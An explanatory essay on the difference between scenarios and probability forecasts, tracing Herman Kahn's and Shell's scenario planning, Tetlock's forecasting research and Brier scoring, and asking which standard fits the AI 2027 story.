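# Scenarios or forecasts: which standard should AI 2027 be judged by?

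## What is the difference between a scenario and a forecast?

A scenario is a described course of future events, which its author may or may not think likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, that someone can later check against the facts. Governments, companies and researchers use both to prepare for the future, and the same event can turn up in either. Here is an invented event, a bank that replaces staff with artificial intelligence (AI), written in three ways:

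- As a scenario: "In March 2028 one of America's largest banks dismisses 12,000 people whose work AI systems now do, and by the summer its rivals have followed."
- As a vague prediction: "AI could well cost a lot of bank staff their jobs in the next few years."
- As a probability forecast: "There is a 70% chance that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, at least one of the ten largest US banks by assets will announce a cut of 10,000 or more jobs in a press release or regulatory filing and name AI as a reason."

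The scenario is the most vivid of these and commits its author to the least. If no bank has dismissed anybody by the end of 2028, the author can fairly reply that the story was about something that could happen. The vague prediction sounds more committed, but it is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how many staff are "a lot" or whether "could well" means 30% or 80%.

Vague wording of this sort can do damage. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, recall that in 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30% and told Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report later explained that he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy reportedly took it as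 something better. This is one anecdote, and partly hearsay, but experiments also show that people interpret such words differently. When researchers asked people to put a number on the word "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

The probability forecast leaves much less room for misreading. It has a number, a closing date and criteria, fixed beforehand, for resolving it, which means deciding whether the event happened. But under strict criteria, the forecast resolves No if the largest cut that any bank blames on AI is 9,500 jobs, or if a bank dismisses 20,000 people and cites only "efficiency". Whoever writes the question has to balance what people want to know against what a stranger could settle from public documents.

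### Three kinds of scenario

Futurists have argued over the meaning of "scenario" since the 1960s. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tried to settle it in *Defining scenario*. They searched the scenario-planning literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 statements, and kept the 77 that amounted to definitions. They then combined the most common words into a single definition. Under their definition, a scenario is a plausible story about the future of the outside world, meaning the part its users cannot control, and it belongs to a set of stories that differ from one another in some meaningful way.

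Neither "probable" nor "likely" is among the 26 most common words. This is partly because Spaniol and Rowland drew their sample mainly from the school of planning that developed at the oil company Shell, and that school values plausibility. They note that other schools work with probable or preferred futures.

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) has a broader scheme, which sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what can happen, what will happen, or how to reach a target. These questions correspond roughly to exploratory, best-guess and normative scenarios, respectively.

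An exploratory scenario describes something that could happen, and it is usually one of a set. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that planners today typically describe a few contrasting, plausible futures without trying to predict what will happen. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks while competition pushes safety aside.

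Likelihood had little to do with how the Government Office for Science chose its five AI scenarios. For an earlier set, whose method the current one follows, the office picked five major uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed those that were implausible or inconsistent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, which need not be the most probable. The current scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do in response, so that officials can test policies on them. And they overlap, since the office expects the real future to contain elements of each. Their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%, and at the end of 2030 nobody could say which one had happened. The office therefore assigns them no probabilities and tells readers that they are not predictions.

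A normative scenario describes what should happen. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, also calls such scenarios "target-seeking", because the writer starts with an objective and looks for ways to reach it. The AI Futures Project, a small group of AI researchers and forecasters, published a normative scenario called *AI 2040* in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and humanity delays it until 2040. The group recommends this plan but says the story is not its best guess about the future. It does, however, predict that if governments carried out the plan, the effects described in the story would follow. A single document can therefore mix recommendations with predictions, so a reader has to check what the authors claim for each passage.

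A best-guess scenario is the most plausible single story its author can write. For example, a campaign manager might describe how election night will probably go, county by county. The manager thinks this story is more plausible than any other equally detailed one, but may still doubt that every county will vote as described.

Many planners would not call such a text a scenario. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods" and uses "forecast" for the outcomes that people consider most likely. *Scenario types and techniques* includes predictive work among scenarios only because so many practitioners use the word that way. According to the same paper, Herman Kahn, the American strategist who brought "scenario" into planning, would have rejected that usage.

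### Scoring a forecast

To score a probability forecast, a grader waits for it to resolve and then measures how far the stated probability lay from the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who published it in 1950. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the version for yes-or-no events:

Brier score = the average, over all questions, of (f − o)²

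Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For the 70% forecast about the banks, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a bank announces the cut in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

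Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose team won a series of forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence agencies, used Brier's original, two-sided version of the score. It adds the squared error on "the event happens" to the squared error on "the event does not happen". For a yes-or-no question these errors are equal, so the two-sided score is twice the one-sided score. The 70% forecast scores 0.18 if it comes true and 0.98 if it fails, on a scale that runs to 2. The two versions are easy to confuse. Mellers and colleagues state the two-sided formula, but their example of a 60% forecast gives the one-sided scores, 0.16 if it comes true and 0.36 if it fails. Their formula gives 0.32 and 0.72.

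What counts as a good score depends on how hard the questions are. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, early 2026) reported that "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, had a one-sided score of 0.086 on a benchmark that adjusts for difficulty. The best AI models had 0.103. Even very good forecasters are a long way from certainty on this measure, since someone who gave about a 71% chance to every event that happened and 29% to every event that didn't would also score 0.086.

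A grader can learn little from a single question. If the bank cuts happen, someone who gave them a 95% probability will score 0.0025, far better than the 0.09 of someone who said 70%, but may have been reckless and lucky. Over many questions, a grader can also check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast probability was 80% or more, rain fell only about half the time, so those forecasts were overconfident.

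Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding when to take an umbrella. That forecaster's one-sided score would be 0.21. The actual forecasts distinguished wet occasions from dry ones and scored better, at just under 0.10. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and moving towards 0% or 100% when the evidence allows it.

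Brier's main concern was honesty. Older marking schemes tempted weather forecasters to "hedge", that is, to announce whatever would earn the best mark even if they expected something else. The squared error removes the temptation, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p but announces f. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)²; otherwise the score is f². The score that the forecaster should expect is therefore

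p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, which depends only on p. The other term, (f − p)², is smallest when f equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting their real belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of the forecasting site, discusses a simpler rule in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct answer, so higher is better. The table compares the two rules for a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and considers announcing a different probability.

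| Announced probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected score under the simpler rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A forecaster does best under the simpler rule by feigning certainty, but under the Brier score that is the worst choice in the table. Brier wrote that a forecaster who thinks he can beat the system with unjustified probabilities of zero or one is "fooling nobody but himself". However, scoring requires a stated probability and an agreed way to resolve the question, and a story normally has neither.

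### AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Scott Alexander (a blogger), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a long web story about the arrival of superintelligence. *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 and follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems grow more capable. The story then splits into two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown".

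AI 2027 looks like an exploratory scenario, but it has the stated aim of a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and name predictive accuracy as their goal. Three months later, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published *Advanced AI*, which has a similar format, with dated entries, an invented leading company called FrontierAI and alternative endings. But they offered five such stories and said they were not trying to predict a single outcome.

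AI 2027 says that in mid-2025, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for their user, "struggle to get widespread usage". Anyone can compare that sentence with what happened in 2025, but to score it, they would first have to decide how much usage counts as widespread and then work out how probable the five writers thought it was. A planner in the tradition of Kahn or Shell would advise against scoring it.

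## Why did Herman Kahn and Shell's planners deny that their scenarios were predictions?

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios because he was studying a kind of war that nobody had fought. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he joined RAND, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. There he studied how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might start and end. The Air Force's generals had been through the Second World War, but it had taught them little about a war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Christianity Today quotes Kahn as saying there was "a dearth of people with relevant practical experience" of such wars. He hoped that scenarios would give planners "ersatz experience" instead.

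Kahn defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where someone must make a decision. For example, a scenario might have the Soviet government evacuate Moscow during a crisis over Berlin. The US president must then decide whether the Soviets are protecting their people or preparing to attack, and an officer who works through the story may notice that nobody has planned for that decision. That makes the exercise worthwhile even if the evacuation never happens. Millett (2014) explains in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn used such stories to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could end in very different ways. Kahn stressed that the stories were hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities in them.

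Likelihood still played some part in Kahn's thinking. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, collects his mixed statements on the subject. Kahn wrote that a scenario "ought not to be used as a predictive device", and his list of aims for this kind of work, which begins with stretching the imagination, does not include forecasting. But he also called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario. He compared his job to describing the important horses in a race without picking the winner. A horse could be important either because it would probably win or because the payoff would be spectacular if it did.

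Calling a scenario a description also gives its author less to answer for if it turns out to be wrong. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a journal issue that grew out of an American commission on the future, Kahn remarked that people who "describe" the future and get it wrong bear less responsibility than people who recommend policies. His main point was that anyone who recommends a policy should first search hard for ways it might go wrong, though the remark does sound like an excuse.

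### The "surprise-free" projection

Kahn came closer to forecasting in *The Year 2000*, which he published with Anthony Wiener in 1967. They started with thirteen long-term trends they expected to continue, such as urbanisation and the spread of literacy, and then projected population, national income and other quantities forward to 2000. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined in their article for *Toward the Year 2000* as "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". The projection gave them a "standard world", from which they derived several "canonical variations".

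This sounds like a forecast, but Kahn and Wiener warned that a surprise-free projection could be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have a probability far below 1%. If its probability were 0.5%, for example, it would be about five times as likely as the average alternative but would still fail 199 times out of 200, so a reader who saw it fail would learn almost nothing about whether it was a good choice. Kahn and Wiener were not always this cautious. In the article, they also called the standard world and its variations "the likely worlds of the future".

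They did expect surprises, and they listed what a surprise-free projection made in 1900 would probably have missed by 1933, including the First World War, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression. Their own standard world had the same weakness. It projected a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but it also included the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed by then. This fits Kahn's view that large, slow trends are much easier to project than chains of political events.

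### One hundred innovations

*The Year 2000* also contains a list of 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Because these have a deadline, they can be graded, and Richard Albright had a panel do so in 2002. According to Muehlhauser, eight experts with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "Not Yet". Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

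About 45% of the items passed. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field reached 50%. The top-rated items included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The experts gave some of their worst ratings to human hibernation for months or years and to the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found to argue a "great likelihood" for each innovation, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered that, read charitably, a "great likelihood" might mean as little as 65%. But Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money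 bets, give or take a factor of five, or roughly 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser therefore inferred that they gave the items on the main list more than 83%. Their article supports this, since it says innovation in the areas on that list "will almost certainly occur".

On that reading, they were badly overconfident. Someone who gave each of the 100 items an 83% chance, and saw 45 come true, would have a one-sided Brier score of about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

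The grading has weaknesses too. Many items are so vague that the experts disagreed about them, and one, "new techniques in adult education", could hardly have failed to appear. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same innovations, so there are no rival forecasts to compare with Kahn and Wiener's. Kahn and Wiener had written that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser took this disclaimer to cover the big scenarios but not the list. That seems right, because if authors say that something will almost certainly happen by 2000, readers can fairly check in 2000 whether it did.

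### Pierre Wack's case against forecasting

By the end of the 1960s, Kahn was offering his methods to companies. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes planners who had lost faith in forecasting because forecasts extrapolated recent economic figures and had led companies to invest millions in futures that never happened. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took part in a 1967 Hudson Institute exercise that explored scenarios up to 2000. Wack later led Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981.

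Wack (1985) argues in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today. They are right most of the time, so managers come to rely on their forecasts, which then fail when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

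Wack thought better forecasters would not solve the problem, because uncertainty had become a "basic structural feature" of business and no amount of studying past behaviour could yield a single right projection. However, his examples are mostly forecasts of a single number or a narrow range, so they do not count against forecasts that give probabilities. An economist who had put the chance of a recession in 1982 at 30%, for example, would have given managers a reason to prepare for one.

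Wack did believe that some of the future could be predicted. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Wack called such consequences "predetermined elements" because the event that causes them has already happened. The flood warning is a precise forecast, but Wack objected to forecasting the whole future this way because there are seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single projection. A planner therefore has to separate them from what is really uncertain and show managers both.

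Shell's early scenarios did this badly. While working for Shell in France, Wack had combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, to get four scenarios. In 1971 the London planners produced another four:

- In Scenario I, the world continues without surprises, much as Shell's existing plans assumed.
- In Scenario II, the governments of oil-producing countries triple their tax take after negotiations in 1975, and economic growth and demand for oil fall.
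- In Scenario III, the world economy grows half as fast as in Scenario I, and weak demand limits the price of oil.
- In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power take business from oil.

Wack thought the four scenarios were reasonable and internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them. The managers were used to taking risks, but when they decided whether to spend $50 million on exploration in the North Sea, they could draw on geological theory and on what other drillers had found in similar rock. The scenarios set out uncertainties without giving them any such basis for judgement. Wack called these "first-generation" scenarios and thought they were useful mainly for helping planners ask better questions.

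To find those questions, his team studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would do better to raise prices than to keep raising production. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it would then earn more money than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. According to Wack, no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. So no country was willing to supply the extra oil that Shell's plans relied on, and a supply crisis that had seemed possible began to look predetermined.

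The planners presented two families of scenarios to top management in September 1972. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether companies, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. In the B family, enough oil remained available. The planners wrote the B scenarios largely to show how much would have to go right. One of them, nicknamed "three miracles", required huge discoveries of oil, producing countries happy to run down their reserves, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of providing its share of the discoveries. If there were only four regions and their chances were independent, the probability that all would succeed was 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

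Shell's planners did use probabilities, at least to discredit the future that their managers were counting on. Wack also writes that the A family of scenarios emerged as the most likely outcome, which is a prediction, though a broad one.

Top management was impressed, but Wack later found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. This shocked him and changed his idea of what scenarios were for. His team had first tried to write scenarios that they "would not be ashamed of when we subsequently compared them with reality". Now the team wanted to change managers' mental models, the beliefs about how the world works on which managers based their decisions. Wack called scenarios that did this "decision scenarios", and he thought that any others would have almost no effect.

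Under this planning standard, a scenario is good if it improves its users' understanding and decisions. It can succeed despite being inaccurate if it leads managers to drop a false assumption, and it fails if everyone ignores it, even if it is accurate.

### Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab exporters cut production and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell's management was prepared for "the eventuality—if not the timing" of the crisis. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, has since gone through the company's scenario books, and his findings in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) help to show how much Shell foresaw.

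| Date | What Shell's planners envisaged |
|---|---|
| January 1971 | An oil price of no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975 and $3.50 by 1985 |
| September 1972 | A disruption of supply in 1975 |
| January 1973 | A price of $6.15 in the highest of the scenarios |
| May 1973 | A threat to the well-being of the industrialised world, on what the authors called "an extreme assumption" |

The planners identified the right danger and, broadly, the right cause, but their timing was off by about two years and their highest price was far too low. Jefferson says that before joining Shell he gave its chairman a best guess of $10–12, and that this proved right. He published this account about fifty years later, but if he remembers correctly, his single guess was closer than any price in a set of scenarios meant to cover a wide range of futures.

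Wack writes that by 1973 his team did not know when the disruption would come or how high prices would go, "But we knew it would happen." A warning without a date is hard to prove wrong, as a forecast scorer would object, but how much the date mattered to Shell depended on the decision. The planners tested how much the company would regret preparing for a crisis that came 5 or 15 years late, because a new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay for itself. An error of two years made little difference to whether Shell should build another refinery, though it would have mattered a great deal to a trader deciding how much oil to store that winter.

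Shell's planners told its exploration business that it was about to lose most of its oil concessions, and told its refiners and marketers that they were about to become a low-growth industry. They also warned governments, and *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that Wack and others were still visiting oil-consuming countries in October 1973, the month the embargo began. Shell (2013) says it gained billions of dollars from the scenarios by selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them.

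### How much did the scenarios achieve?

To check that figure, one would need to know what Shell would have sold without the scenarios and subtract what the scenarios cost. According to Jefferson, the early scenarios encouraged Shell to move into coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 it made the expensive mistake of buying half of a company with a new type of nuclear reactor. Shell sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices.

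Other oil companies also expected trouble. Turnbull notes that some, like Shell, warned governments of shortages, and Andersson mentions a 1967 study in which BP foresaw producers restricting supply. Shell's managers may have been unusual in acting on the warning, but the evidence for that is mixed. Wack admits that most of them had not done so by late 1972, and that the embargo convinced any who still doubted his 1973 scenarios. Any manager who cancelled a refinery after the price of oil quadrupled might have done so without a scenario.

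Accounts also differ on when Shell's best-known scenario image appeared. Wack compares the company in 1973 to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and calls that year's scenarios "The Rapids". Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the oil crisis began. Shell's documents from 1972 and early 1973 do contain the warning, but Jefferson's account suggests that Wack's version was tidier than what managers saw at the time.

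Historians disagree about how much these scenarios influenced Shell. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook questions whether they affected the company's operations and sees the method more as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull has some sympathy with this view but finds evidence in Wack's papers that his work influenced the company, and in British government archives that the method influenced Edward Heath's government. Andersson thinks the management literature has mythologised the scenarios. She reads them as tools with which Shell hoped to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had a future. If she is right, a scenario could serve Shell well without improving anybody's understanding, so "usefulness" is an unclear test unless we specify to whom the scenario was useful.

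The planners' later record was uneven. Jefferson says that he began to suspect in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, but that only one member of the scenario team supported him. He calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who paid too little attention to the risk of another oil shock and prepared too late for the collapse in prices that followed. The introduction to Wack's article is more favorable. It says that Shell sold its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while its competitors were stockpiling. Jefferson is not a neutral source, since he is describing arguments with colleagues in which he believes he was right. But he also credits scenarios with practical successes, such as one called "Hard Times" that he used in 1981 to persuade Shell's European refiners not to expand.

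### Plausible or probable?

Scenario planners never agreed whether to use probabilities. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write that American planners came to assign likelihoods to their scenarios, while the French concentrated on what should happen. Wack and Newland knew both approaches but insisted on plausibility instead.

The national labels are slightly too simple. Kahn kept probabilities out of his war scenarios, but he and Wiener thought that stating the odds at which one would bet could be more useful than calling something "unlikely". Shell started the 1970s with a study called "A Probabilistic Approach", which, according to Jefferson, included a section on writing scenarios.

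Wilkinson and Kupers report that Wack at first let his team consider any scenario that nobody could rule out by logical reasoning, but this produced too many to be useful. Shell nevertheless kept its emphasis on plausibility, partly because it made hard subjects easier to discuss. Managers could talk about a story in which their business shrank without having to side for or against the chief executive. If the planners had given that story a 60% chance, the meeting might well have turned into an argument about the number.

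Shell's planners left out probabilities, but managers still supplied their own. By the mid-1970s Shell commonly produced three scenarios at a time, and managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the planners usually produced two instead.

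## Why do Tetlock and other forecast scorers demand probabilities and dates?

In 1984 American experts disagreed about where the Soviet Union was heading. Many liberals feared that President Reagan's hostility would drive Moscow back towards Stalinism, or even into a nuclear war. Conservatives tended to think the Soviet system could not change. Then Mikhail Gorbachev took power and began reforms so radical that by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that nobody came close to predicting this, yet almost everybody felt vindicated. Conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said the Soviet economy had been crumbling anyway.

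Without dated probabilities on record, nobody could hold either side to what it had expected. So Tetlock started asking experts for forecasts before events happened and scoring those forecasts afterwards.

### Expert Political Judgment

The project ran for almost twenty years, and Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They made about 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*).

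A typical question had three possible answers. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the answers, so 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Tetlock scored each expert on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

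These scores mean little without a comparison, so Tetlock used several benchmarks. One was chance, which assigns equal probability to each of the three possible answers and which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Another was a simple rule that always predicts more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than the simple rule, while formal statistical models beat everybody.

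People often summarise this as "experts are no better than chimps", which is unfair to the experts. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the answers already narrowed down, so nobody could earn points for knowing that an economy would not grow by a million per cent. But experts did no better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. When Tetlock described the project to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he guessed that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock thinks that sums up the data fairly.

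The experts' politics, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehogs" and "foxes", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere. They were more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and they said "moreover" more often than "however". Foxes draw on many small ideas, some of which conflict, and readily say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than chance, while the foxes beat chance and sometimes the simple rule, though not by much.

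The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors went in different directions and cancelled out. Someone who reads only one hedgehog doesn't get the benefit of this averaging.

Foxes also learned more from being wrong. Suppose an expert is 80% confident that hardliners control the Kremlin. She thinks an arms treaty has a 20% chance if she is right about this and a 60% chance if she is wrong, and then the two sides sign a treaty. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to

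(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

When events surprised them, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount this rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In the invented example, a typical fox would end up about 67% confident and a typical hedgehog about 76%. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in a view after it had led them to a wrong prediction.

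### The excuses

Tetlock also catalogued what experts said when their forecasts failed. Three of the excuses matter most here, and each is easy to illustrate:

- "It almost happened." Someone who predicted that Canada would break up could point to Quebec's referendum of 1995, in which separation lost by about one percentage point.
- "Only the timing was off." The same person could say that Quebec will still leave, just not yet. Shell's reputation for having foreseen the oil crisis of 1973 rests partly on this excuse.
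- "It was the right mistake." Someone who wrongly predicted that a country would build nuclear weapons could say that a false alarm was better than no warning.

Any of these excuses can be true, and the Quebec vote really was close. But experts rarely accepted such excuses from rivals, and almost nobody argued that an opponent's failed prediction should be forgiven because it had nearly come true. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to give hedgehogs credit for their excuses, they still trailed the foxes. Some hedgehogs replied that the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. But their views of those trends conflicted, so most of them had to be wrong about the long run too.

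A claim can't be tested if the expert who made it can use all the excuses on it. Suppose an expert says "Quebec will leave Canada". If Quebec leaves, the expert was right. If separation narrowly loses a vote, the expert can say the claim was almost right, and if it loses heavily, that the claim was early. If the separatists give up altogether, the expert can call the claim a useful warning that made the government in Ottawa more careful. The expert never has to admit being wrong, so nobody can use the outcome to judge whether the expert understands Canada.

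A probability and a date make most of this unnecessary. Someone who gave separation a 60% chance by the end of 2000 gets a Brier score of 0.36 when it doesn't happen, however close it came. If they thought the vote would be close, they could have said 50% and scored better. If they were unsure about the timing, they could have said 10% by 1995, 25% by 2000 and 50% by 2020, and a grader could score each date separately. A forecaster who considers a false alarm the right mistake can still report their honest probability and let the government decide how many false alarms to accept.

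### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock describes *Expert Political Judgment* as "cursing the darkness". He next tried to find out how much people could improve at forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, planned to start with 2,400 volunteers.

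The questions included whether Greece would leave the euro, whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power, and how far Spanish and German bond yields would diverge. IARPA wanted quick, clear answers, so most questions closed within a year. It chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, because nobody can show much skill on questions that are obvious or too hard to predict.

The Good Judgment Project won comfortably. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that its Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals over four years and more than 400 questions. If a rival averaged 0.20, the project would have averaged between 0.06 and 0.15. The rivals included the other research groups, an official control group, and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts could use classified information. This is the winning team's own summary, but IARPA oversaw the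 scoring and archived the forecasts for others to inspect.

The group achieved this result partly by selecting promising forecasters, training them in probability, having them work in teams and combining their answers statistically. The statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then often pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. Tetlock explains this last step with the example of five advisers who each see a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they all rely on the same satellite photograph, the best answer is still about 70%. If they rely on different sources, such as a photograph, an informant and an intercepted message, the combined evidence may justify 85%. Pushing the average this way helped the group win, but Tetlock admits that it occasionally went badly wrong.

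If thousands of people call coin tosses, a few will do very well one year by luck and then drop back to average the next. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how a forecasting project put the top 2% of its forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they avoided this drop two years in a row. That is hard to attribute to luck, though working with other excellent forecasters may also have raised their scores. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says that superforecasters looking about 400 days ahead were roughly as accurate as ordinary participants looking 80 days ahead.

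Intelligence and open-mindedness helped forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters also spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts, but they did not change them with every headline. Tetlock says that some people change their minds too slowly and others too readily, and that good forecasters have to guard against both. The best forecasters also used the whole probability scale and could tell a 55% chance from a 45% one, while the worst mostly stuck to "yes", "no" and "maybe".

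### What public scores do

Inaccurate forecasters often do well in public life. Journalists tend to prefer decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes, as CXO Advisory notes in a summary of Tetlock's book, and the organisations that buy forecasts seldom check them. Gardner and Tetlock describe how Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, found as a US Army statistician during the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. When he warned his superiors, he learned that the commanding general already knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

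A score changes what it pays to say. When Tetlock's experts were 85% sure of something, they were right only about 65% to 70% of the time. Take the middle of that range, 67.5%. On yes-or-no questions, their average Brier score would be

0.675 × (1 − 0.85)² + 0.325 × (0 − 0.85)² = 0.25

An expert who gives 85% as the probability for every prediction, but is right only 67.5% of the time, gets a Brier score of 0.25. Answering 50% every time would give the same score, so overconfidence cancels out the benefit of what the expert knows. Saying 67.5% instead would improve the score to 0.22, since lower is better. The expert who is 85% sure will probably seem more impressive on television, but a public league table would rank the one who is 67.5% sure higher.

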